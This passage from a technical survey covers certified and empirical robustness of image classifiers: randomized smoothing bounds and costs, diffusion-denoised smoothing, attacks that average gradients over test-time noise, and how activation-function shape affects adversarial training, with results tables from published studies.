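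Sampling makes the radius smaller, especially when there are few samples. If 99,000 of 100,000 copies vote for A, the lower bound on pA is about 0.989 and the radius is just under 1.15. If 99 of 100 copies do, the bound drops to about 0.91 and the radius to 0.67. The procedure also sets pB to 1 − pA, as if every other vote went to a single class. Cohen and colleagues found that most of the remaining votes usually go to one runner-up, so this has little effect on the radius in practice.

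With pB = 1 − pA, the formula becomes R = σΦ⁻¹(pA), Ford and colleagues' half-space formula. They had to assume a flat boundary, but here a flat boundary is the worst case, so the result holds for every boundary.

The theorem can also be stated in terms of a Lipschitz constant. If h(x) is a class's share of the vote, then Φ⁻¹(h(x)) changes by at most 1/σ per unit of distance, so a perturbation δ changes it by at most ‖δ‖/σ. This bound doesn't depend on the learned weights, and it shrinks in proportion to ‖δ‖. The bound in the stability argument for bounded ReLU doesn't depend on the weights either, but it doesn't shrink in proportion to ‖δ‖.

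### The guarantee belongs to the vote

If f classifies 99% of the noisy copies correctly with σ = 0.5, the vote stays correct for any change to the image shorter than 1.16, but f itself can still misclassify the image after a tiny change. Training with noise and then using the network without the vote therefore gives no guarantee.

The vote helps by averaging out small pockets of errors near the image. It can't move a flat boundary farther away, and Cohen and colleagues prove that smoothing a two-class linear classifier leaves every answer unchanged. The earlier linear unit, with its margin of 4.6, is 3.3 from its boundary with or without a vote. The theorem certifies that same distance if the vote shares are known exactly.

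Adding a vote to the 2017 defence would therefore have produced a guarantee, but only against small perturbations. With the CIFAR-10 setting of σ = 0.05, even a unanimous vote over 100,000 noisy copies would have certified a radius of only 0.19, whereas Carlini and Wagner's attack on the noise-trained network needed an average distortion of 0.66. On MNIST, with σ = 0.3, the largest certifiable radius would have been 1.14, against an average attack distortion of 2.66. Certifying useful radii requires more noise than Zantedeschi and colleagues used, and more noise lowers accuracy.

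### The first ImageNet results

In 2019, smoothing was the only method that could certify a classifier for full-size ImageNet photographs. Cohen and colleagues used ResNet-50 as the base network and tested 500 images. The table gives the percentage classified correctly at each certified radius, where a radius of zero means ordinary accuracy.

| σ | Radius 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
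| 0.25 | 67 | 49 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.50 | 57 | 46 | 37 | 29 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.00 | 44 | 38 | 33 | 26 | 19 | 12 |

Raising σ extends the range of the certificates but lowers accuracy on clean images, from 67% to 44%. The zeros come from sampling. Even if every copy agrees, a finite sample can't show that the true vote share is 100%, so each σ has a maximum certified radius. At σ = 0.25 with 100,000 copies, that maximum is about 0.95.

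A radius of 0.5 is small. It lets an attacker change one value in the image by half the range from black to white, or a thousand values by 4 steps out of 255 each. But a better attack cannot lower a certified accuracy of 49%, whereas it could lower the 40% or 50% that many defences reported under PGD. The only uncertainty is statistical, since each certificate has at most a one in a thousand chance of being wrong.

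### Removing the noise before classifying

In noise training, one network must learn both to handle the noise and to recognise the object. Denoised smoothing, which Salman and colleagues introduced in 2020, uses a separate denoiser to remove the noise. The theorem still applies because it assumes nothing about f, which can be a denoiser followed by an ordinary classifier that was never trained on noisy images.

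In *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) noticed that diffusion models were already excellent denoisers. These models generate pictures by starting from pure noise and removing it step by step, and they are trained to predict a clean image from a noisy one at many noise levels. To use one for smoothing, Carlini and colleagues found the step whose noise level matched σ, rescaled the noisy image accordingly, and ran the model once. They combined a public diffusion model with a public classifier that scores 88.6% on clean ImageNet photographs, and trained nothing themselves. Certified accuracy at a radius of 0.5 rose from a previous best of 57% to 71.1%.

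Running the model once worked better than the usual step-by-step process. Each step adds fresh noise, and the model fills in realistic details that may belong to another object. A single pass gives a blurrier but more faithful picture. A newer sampling method that adds no fresh noise did even better on CIFAR-10, but needed 35 runs of the model for each copy. Training on many noise levels also helped. On CIFAR-10 images with noise of σ = 0.5, a classifier scored 60.1% after a denoiser trained only at that level cleaned the images, and 72.3% after a standard diffusion model did.

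Heavy noise remains a problem because the denoiser adds features of the wrong class, even in a single pass. At a radius of 3, the public models certified only 13.1% of images, while the best specially trained network certified 23.4%.

Most later work tries to fix the denoiser's mistakes or make the classifier tolerate them. Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues brought adversarial training back for this purpose in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025). For each training image, they use the gradient to find noise that the denoiser handles especially badly, then train the classifier on the resulting image. The table compares certified accuracy on ImageNet, in per cent.

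| Method | 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise-trained ResNet-50, 2019 | 49 | 37 | 19 | 12 |
| Best specially trained networks by 2022 | 57 | 44.6 | 30.4 | 23.4 |
| Public denoiser and classifier, 2022 | 71.1 | 54.3 | 29.5 | 13.1 |
| Classifier trained on badly denoised images, 2025 | 74 | 64 | 40 | 29 |

The 2025 figures come from only 100 test images, so each has a standard error of four to five points. The three-point lead at a radius of 0.5 could easily be chance, and the ten-point lead at 1.0 is about two standard errors. The improvement at 3.0 is more convincing. With the same classifier, Hedayatnia and colleagues' method certified 74% of images at a radius of 0.5 and 29% at 3.0, compared with 68% and 22% for training on randomly chosen noise.

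Even without a denoiser, plain noise training is no longer the best way to prepare a network for the vote. On CIFAR-10 at a radius of 0.5, it certified 43.0% of images, and training on adversarial examples made against the smoothed classifier raised this to 57.6%.

*Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) avoids using the same noise level σ for every image. In *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing*, Shpilevskiy, Lyu and colleagues (2025) treat denoising as a long series of small noisy steps that adapt to the image, and use tools from differential privacy to add up the guarantee across them. They report that this can improve both certified and ordinary accuracy on ImageNet.

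### The cost of a certificate

The largest radius a sample can certify grows very slowly with the number of copies. If the classifier assigns every copy to the same class, the limits at 99.9% confidence are as follows.

| Noisy copies | Largest certifiable radius |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1.50σ |
| 1,000 | 2.46σ |
| 10,000 | 3.20σ |
| 100,000 | 3.81σ |
| 1,000,000 | 4.35σ |

Each tenfold increase in copies adds less than the one before. With 100,000 copies, Cohen and colleagues took 110 seconds to certify one ImageNet photograph on a single graphics processor. At that rate, certifying the standard set of 50,000 test images takes more than 1,500 processor-hours, according to *RRISE* (2026).

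Answering without a certificate takes much less computation. A vote of 100 copies took 0.15 seconds and gave the right answer for 65% of images, with abstentions on another 12%. But an attacker can exploit the abstentions, because the certificate rules out only a wrong winner in the true vote. A change slightly shorter than R can leave the top two classes almost level, and a small vote then often fails to find a clear winner.

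Two proposals from 2026 reduce the sampling. *RRISE* trains a second network to predict the vote shares and calibrates its predictions once, so that the radii are valid with high probability. Such calibration usually gives a guarantee across images like those in the calibration set, which is weaker than the guarantee from a separate statistical test for each image. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) treats the network as linear near the image and uses this approximation to calculate the effect of the noise. It reports certification nearly ten times as fast, with higher certified accuracy than standard smoothing.

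The loss of clean accuracy has been harder to avoid. Even with the diffusion denoiser, the classifier's accuracy fell from 88.6% on clean photographs to 82.8% at σ = 0.25, 77.1% at 0.5 and 60.0% at 1.0. Some of this loss is inevitable, since enough noise makes any picture unrecognisable.

Networks with a known Lipschitz constant need neither noise nor sampling. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026) points out that nearly every standard network has a Lipschitz constant, but that nobody knows its value after ordinary training. Designers therefore build each layer so that it cannot enlarge the difference between two inputs. The product of the layers' constants is then at most 1, and one run of the network gives a certificate with no statistical uncertainty. These networks have long been less accurate on large datasets. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) scaled them to between one and two billion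 parameters and improved on earlier Lipschitz networks by up to 8% at a radius of 1 on ImageNet. They left out attention, the mechanism behind most current large models, because its Lipschitz constant is hard to control.

### A weak guarantee for every pixel at once

Smoothing with Gaussian noise certifies an L2 distance, but many attacks limit the largest change to any pixel instead. If every one of n values changes by the same amount e, the L2 distance is e√n. An L2 radius R therefore guarantees an L∞ distance of only R/√n. A photograph of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so for a radius of 0.5

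0.5 / √150,528 ≈ 0.0013,

or about 0.33 steps on the scale from 0 to 255. An ordinary image file can't even record a change that small. A radius of 3.0, which the best method in the table certified for 29% of images, still guarantees less than two steps. To cover 4 steps, a common limit in tests of ImageNet classifiers, the radius would have to be about 6.1. With 100,000 copies this requires σ of at least 1.6 and a unanimous vote.

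Cohen and colleagues also proved that, under Gaussian noise, the vote shares alone cannot certify any change longer than R, because some base classifier with the same vote shares would make g give a different answer. An L∞ limit larger than R/√n permits such changes, so a guarantee for it would need other information about the network or another kind of noise.

In principle, higher resolution does not weaken the per-pixel guarantee. Doubling an image's height and width lets a classifier average each block of four pixels, which halves the noise, so it can tolerate twice the σ and certify twice the radius. Since √n also doubles, R/√n stays the same. In practice, though, researchers have used similar σ for small and large images. A radius of 0.5 guarantees 2.3 steps on a CIFAR-10 image, seven times as many as on an ImageNet photograph.

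### Attacks beyond the radius

The theorem does not rule out adversarial examples just beyond R, though the smoothed classifier is often more robust than its certificate guarantees. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* reports that attacks on a smoothed ImageNet classifier found an adversarial example within 1.5R for 17% of certified images and within 2R for 53%.

An attacker may also have no reason to keep the total change small. Tong, Guo and colleagues (2020) argued in *Towards Robustness Against Unsuspicious Adversarial Examples* that people pay little attention to the background of a picture, so an attacker can change it heavily without arousing suspicion. Their dual-perturbation attack allows five times as much distortion in the background as in the foreground, where the distortion is kept small. They tested smoothed classifiers on 32 × 32 pixel photographs in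 six classes, taking a vote over 100 noisy copies of each photograph. The table gives accuracy in per cent and the largest total L2 distortion allowed for each attack.

| σ | No attack | Up to 1.27 | Up to 2.55 | Up to 3.82 | Up to 5.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 71.4 | 29.7 | 6.7 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| 0.5 | 61.7 | 31.6 | 11.8 | 3.1 | 1.3 |
| 1.0 | 47.7 | 28.2 | 14.4 | 6.0 | 1.5 |

Tong and colleagues called smoothing generally fragile against this attack, but they did not compare the distortions with certified radii. At σ = 0.25, even the weakest attack's distortion exceeds 0.95, the largest radius that could be certified with 100,000 copies. The strongest attack's distortion exceeds the corresponding limit at every σ in the table. These results do not contradict the theorem, but they show that an L2 radius is a poor measure of what a person would find suspicious, since an image's background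 can change a great deal while the image still plainly shows the same object.

### Noise at test time without a proof

Some defences add noise at test time without taking a vote or certifying anything. Parametric noise injection, which Zhezhi He and colleagues proposed in 2019, adds Gaussian noise to parts of the network, such as its weights or activations, and learns how much to add in each layer during adversarial training. Because the noise changes on every run, the gradient does too, so an attack direction computed from one draw of the noise may not work on the next.

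Attackers usually respond to the noise by running the network many times on the same image, computing a gradient each time and following the mean, which estimates the gradient of the average loss. The random parts of the gradients tend to cancel, leaving the part they share. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner used this approach in 2018 against defences that relied on randomness.

Suppose that noise makes each component of the gradient vary with a standard deviation ten times its mean. A single gradient then has the right sign for about 54% of the pixels. The average of 400 gradients has a standard deviation half the mean and the right sign for about 98% of the pixels. If an attacker on the linear unit can change each pixel by 0.3, following one gradient lowers the margin of 4.6 by about 0.9, while following the average lowers it by about 11.3. The attack now needs 400 times as many gradients per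 step, but the noise has not moved the adversarial examples any further away. Ordinary PGD also gets some of the benefit of averaging, because it draws fresh noise at every step and the errors partly cancel.

Tong and colleagues averaged gradients over the noise to attack a classifier that used only one noisy copy of the image, with σ = 0.5. Its accuracy fell from 66.0% to 19.8% when the attack could change foreground pixels by up to 4 steps and background pixels by up to 20, and to 3.2% when both limits doubled. These are large changes, so we can infer little about smaller attacks, but the randomness clearly did not stop the attacker from finding a useful direction.

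Test-time noise can still provide protection if it changes the average answer as well as the gradients. For Gaussian noise on the image, the smoothing theorem bounds the effect of an attack. If σ = 0.5 and the model answers correctly on 99% of noisy copies, a change of length 0.5 cannot lower that share below 91%. A single noisy copy would then give the wrong answer at most 9% of the time. An attacker who can submit the image repeatedly will eventually get a wrong answer, even though the majority answer over all possible noisy copies stays correct. Noise inside the network does not provide such a bound by itself, but the theorem allows f to be random, so a defender can obtain one by also adding Gaussian noise to the image and taking the majority vote.

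## The choice of activation in adversarially trained networks

Capping activations helps an ordinary network only a little and has no clear benefit in a noise-trained one, but it might matter more in a network trained on adversarial examples. Adversarial training depends on finding strong attacks at every step, and the shape of the activation function affects how easy they are to find. Researchers have mostly tested this idea with smooth activation functions and rarely with capped ones.

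### Two uses of the gradient

Adversarial training computes two gradients, one for the inner attack on the pixels and one for updating the weights, and both pass through every activation function.

ReLU's slope jumps from 0 to 1 where the pre-activation crosses zero. A unit with a pre-activation of −0.1 contributes nothing to the gradient, even though a small change to the image could switch it on. Softplus, (1/α) log(1 + exp(αx)), replaces this kink with a smooth bend. With α = 10, its slope is 0.27 at −0.1 and 0.73 at 0.1, so units just below zero still contribute to the gradient.

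Bounded ReLU has a second kink at its cap and is flat above it. When every unit in the earlier toy network was saturated, the gradient was zero for every pixel, so PGD would never leave its random starting point. Adversarial training would then amount to training on random noise. Real networks saturate only some of their units, so the harm should be smaller, but adversarial training can fail almost completely when the inner attack has poor gradients, as happened with k-WTA.

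### Smooth activations

Xie, Tan and colleagues (2020), in *Smooth Adversarial Training*, tested the two gradients separately. They trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet with one-step PGD examples at a distortion of 4/255. The network always used ReLU to compute its outputs, but they replaced ReLU's slope with softplus's when computing some gradients. The table gives accuracy in per cent, using 200-step PGD at the same distortion for the figures under attack.

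| Gradients that used the softplus slope | Clean | Attacked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.8 | 33.0 |
| Inner attack | 68.3 | 34.5 |
| Weight updates | 69.4 | 35.8 |
| Both | 68.9 | 36.9 |

All four networks use ReLU once trained, so the differences between them must come from how they were trained. Using softplus to compute the networks' outputs as well raised accuracy under attack to 38.7%. SiLU, x · sigmoid(x), also known as Swish, did best, with 42.3%.

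These functions also differ from ReLU in giving non-zero outputs for negative inputs. To rule this out as the cause, Xie and colleagues designed a smooth function that outputs zero for negative inputs, and it still scored 40.3%. They also changed ELU from the setting at which it is smooth to one that introduces a kink, and accuracy fell from 41.1% to 33.2%. With a version of ELU that is smooth at every setting, accuracy fell by only half a percentage point.

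This is good evidence that kinks in the activation hurt one-step adversarial training on ImageNet. One-step attacks are probably affected most, because they rely on a single gradient. But adding a second step to the inner attack improved the ReLU network by only 0.6 points, so a few more steps do not make up the difference.

The results on CIFAR-10 were less consistent. Xie and colleagues tested ResNet-18 at a distortion of 8 out of 255 with AutoAttack, which counts an image as correct only if all four of its attacks fail. Softplus beat ReLU by 2.3 points and GELU, another smooth function, by 0.7, but SiLU and ELU did worse than ReLU. At the same distortion, *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (2020) reports that SiLU gained 0.8 points without extra unlabelled images and 1.13 with them. The ranking of the other functions changed between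 the two settings, and the paper concludes that ReLU remains a good choice.

### How sharp should the bend be?

In Xie and colleagues' CIFAR-10 test, SiLU's training error was also 4.1% higher than ReLU's, which suggests that the network had trouble fitting the data. In *Low Curvature Activations Reduce Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021), Singla, Singla and colleagues linked this to the activation's largest second derivative, which measures how abruptly its slope changes. They trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with ten-step PGD at 8/255 and tested it with 20-step PGD from five starting points, not AutoAttack. The table gives accuracy under attack, in per cent.

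| Activation | Training images | Test images, end of training | Test images, best checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 82.46 | 49.25 | 51.06 |
| GELU | 65.45 | 49.31 | 50.15 |
| SiLU | 56.15 | 48.91 | 49.41 |

Adversarially trained networks tend to overfit. Their accuracy on attacked test images peaks and then declines, while their accuracy on attacked training images keeps rising. SiLU's smoothness almost eliminated the decline, but mostly because the network fitted the training images less well. ReLU did better than SiLU when training was stopped at the best point. Leaky ReLU, which has a kink at zero but a non-zero slope below it, also reduced overfitting, so an activation doesn't need to be smooth to do this.

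Singla and colleagues argued for activation functions that bend gently, but sharper bends did better in their tests of x · sigmoid(βx), where β sets the sharpness. Accuracy on attacked test images at the end of training rose from 45.24% at β = 0.5 to 50.63% at β = 10. With early stopping, the function with β = 10 beat ReLU by 0.33 percentage points.

Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2021), in *Parameterizing Activation Functions for Adversarial Robustness*, let the network learn the sharpness during training. Their function, PSSiLU, is

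x · (sigmoid(αx) − β) / (1 − β),

where α controls the sharpness and β the response to negative inputs. The whole network shares these two parameters. PSiLU is the same function with β = 0. They trained on CIFAR-10 with ten-step PGD at a distortion of 0.031, about 8 out of 255, and tested with AutoAttack. Some networks also trained on six million synthetic images.

| Activation | ResNet-18 | ResNet-18, synthetic images | WideResNet-28-10 | WideResNet-28-10, synthetic images |
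|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 44.58 | 53.67 | 45.98 | 59.27 |
| SiLU | 46.78 | 54.07 | 47.51 | 55.10 |
| PSiLU | 45.45 | 55.20 | 47.03 | 60.37 |
| PSSiLU | 44.70 | 58.21 | 48.26 | 61.96 |

With synthetic images, PSSiLU beat ReLU by 4.54 points on the smaller network and 2.69 on the larger. Without them, it gained almost nothing on the smaller network. During training, PSiLU moved towards the shape of ReLU, another sign that SiLU's bend is too gentle. β in PSSiLU settled at zero, which makes it identical to PSiLU, yet PSSiLU still scored higher with synthetic images. Dai and colleagues attributed this to easier optimisation, though differences between training runs may also have contributed.

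Yu, Su and Zhu tested sharpness systematically in *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness* (March 2026). They used softplus, SiLU and a third related function, whose largest second derivatives are α/4, α/2 and α respectively, where α is an adjustable sharpness parameter. They trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with DAJAT, a form of adversarial training that uses data augmentation, and ran AutoAttack with a perturbation limit of 8/255. When they plotted accuracy against the largest second derivative, the curves for the three functions nearly coincided up to a value of about 15, and accuracy was highest between 4 and 10.

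| Activation | Largest second derivative | Clean | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| SiLU | 0.5 | 82.53 | 48.08 |
| GELU | 0.8 | 84.88 | 51.69 |
| Sharper SiLU | 7 | 87.24 | 54.79 |
| ReLU | infinite, at the kink | 85.23 | 51.37 |

The best-performing function is x · sigmoid(14x), which never differs from ReLU by more than 0.02. That difference is too small to have much effect on what the trained network can compute, so the gain of 3.4 points over ReLU probably comes from better training, as in Xie and colleagues' experiment with gradients. This also fits Singla and colleagues' result, since their function with β = 10 has a maximum second derivative of 5.

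Yu and colleagues explain the upper end of the range through the curvature of the loss. For a network with one hidden layer and squared error, the second derivative of the loss with respect to an incoming weight is

(vσ′(z)x)² + (f − y)vσ″(z)x²,

where x is the input to that weight, z the unit's pre-activation, v its outgoing weight, σ the activation function and f − y the network's error. A sharp bend makes σ″ large, and adversarial training often leaves large errors to multiply it. The loss can then change abruptly as the weights move, which other researchers have linked to poorer results on new images. When the bend is too gentle, the network behaves almost linearly and has trouble fitting the data.

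This explanation is tentative because the measurements behind it come from networks trained without adversarial examples. Yu and colleagues also trained only one network per setting, and choosing the best of many settings overstates the tuned function's advantage. But the same range gave the best results on CIFAR-100, with a wider network and with two other forms of adversarial training, so chance is unlikely to explain all of these results.

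### What a cap adds

The closest test of bounded ReLU against AutoAttack uses a capped softplus. *RCR-AF* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) clips each pre-activation to between −γ/α and γ/α and then applies softplus with sharpness α. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18 and PGD training, its best network scored 51.96% under AutoAttack, against 49.82% for ReLU and 49.36% for GELU. The paper does not state the distortion, though 8 out of 255 is usual for this test. That network had α = 36 and γ of about 66.7, which puts the cap at 1.85. Below the cap, the function is within 0.02 of ReLU, so it is almost a bounded ReLU with t = 1.85.

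The cap may not have contributed to the gain. The experiments kept γ fixed, so raising α from 5 to 50 both sharpened the bend and lowered the cap from 13.3 to 1.3. At α = 36, the largest second derivative is 9, within the range that Yu, Su and Zhu later found best. Their uncapped softplus beat ReLU by 3.2 points, compared with 2.1 for the capped version, although the two studies trained their networks differently.

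The theoretical case for the cap in *RCR-AF* is also weak. It relies on an upper bound on Rademacher complexity, a measure of how well a class of functions can fit random labels. One step uses the clipped function's Lipschitz constant, 1/(1 + e^−γ), being less than 1, but with γ = 66.7 it is only about 10⁻²⁹ below 1.

Dai and colleagues also tested ReBLU, which returns zero for negative inputs and x + α(√(x² + 1) − 1) for positive ones. At α = −1 it levels off at 1, like a bounded ReLU with a rounded corner. With α learned during adversarial training, ReBLU beat ReLU by between 0.07 and 0.95 points across the four combinations of network and training data. Letting the function bend towards or away from a cap for positive inputs evidently helped little.

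HardTanh leaves inputs between −1 and 1 unchanged and clips the rest to those limits. In *Studying Various Activation Functions and Non-IID Data for Machine Learning Model Robustness*, Dang, Hapuarachchi and colleagues (2025) compared it with ten other functions on CIFAR-10, using a modified ResNet-18 trained on both PGD examples and noisy images. They compared the functions using only FGSM at 8/255, not AutoAttack. They also added Gaussian noise to the images at test time, which can disrupt an attack.

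| Training | ReLU, clean | ReLU, FGSM | HardTanh, clean | HardTanh, FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 epochs, fixed learning rate | 77.08 | 67.96 | 72.56 | 58.54 |
| 200 epochs, falling learning rate | 80.90 | 50.67 | 69.22 | 47.55 |
| 100 epochs, 7 PGD steps | 79.37 | 49.88 | 59.18 | 59.09 |
| 100 epochs, 14 PGD steps | 76.69 | 54.94 | 60.33 | 55.02 |
| 100 epochs, 21 PGD steps | 74.37 | 54.36 | 61.09 | 55.15 |

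HardTanh always lost clean accuracy, by as much as 20 points. Its best result relative to ReLU is suspicious because FGSM lowered its accuracy by only 0.09 points. This more likely reflects a failed attack than near-perfect robustness, since saturated units pass no gradient back to the pixels. The other results are hard to trust too. Changing the learning rate schedule moved ReLU's score by 17 points. With the fixed learning rate, GELU trailed ReLU by 30 points, whereas they were within half a point of each other in the two AutoAttack studies from 2025 and 2026.

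*Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016) reports one older test of ReLU6, the bounded ReLU with a cap of 6, in an Inception v3 ImageNet classifier trained on one-step adversarial examples. The test predates AutoAttack and measures accuracy under two iterative attacks, one aimed at the least likely class and one untargeted.

| Attack and activation | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
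| Least likely class, ReLU | 30.2 | 8.0 | 3.1 | 1.6 |
| Least likely class, ReLU6 | 39.8 | 13.7 | 4.1 | 1.9 |
| Untargeted, ReLU | 28.4 | 23.2 | 21.5 | 21.0 |
| Untargeted, ReLU6 | 31.2 | 26.1 | 23.8 | 23.2 |

ReLU6 did better than ReLU in every column, with no loss of clean accuracy. Under the more damaging attack at each distortion, its advantage was 2.8 points at ε = 2, 5.7 at ε = 4 and 1.0 at ε = 8. But tanh, which is also bounded, did worse than ReLU at ε = 4, with 6.6% accuracy. One-step training left all these networks with little robustness, and a stronger attack might remove ReLU6's advantage.

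No one seems to have published a test of bounded ReLU or ReLU6 that uses PGD for training and AutoAttack for evaluation, although one could be in an appendix, as the ReLU6 results are. A fair test would compare capped and uncapped activations with the same bend at zero, and repeat each training run several times.

### Small gains at low cost

Changing the activation function improves robustness much less than adversarial training does. Undefended CIFAR-10 networks have about 0% accuracy under AutoAttack with a perturbation limit of 8/255, while Dai and colleagues' PGD-trained WideResNet with ReLU reached 45.98%. Adding synthetic images raised this by 13.3 points, and replacing ReLU with PSSiLU added another 2.7.

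RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks defences by their accuracy under AutoAttack. Carlini's *Initial Query*, a prompt for a language model, reproduces an undated copy of the table. The top entry in that copy, published in 2023, scored 71.07%, though newer entries may have overtaken it. That network was far larger than ResNet-18 and was trained on 50 million synthetic images, which probably explains most of its 16-point lead over Yu, Su and Zhu's best result.

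A better activation function still improves robustness while adding very few parameters. With synthetic images and ReLU, moving from ResNet-18 to WideResNet-28-10 raised AutoAttack accuracy by 5.6 points and added 25.3 million parameters. Using PSSiLU in ResNet-18 instead raised accuracy by 4.5 points and added two parameters.
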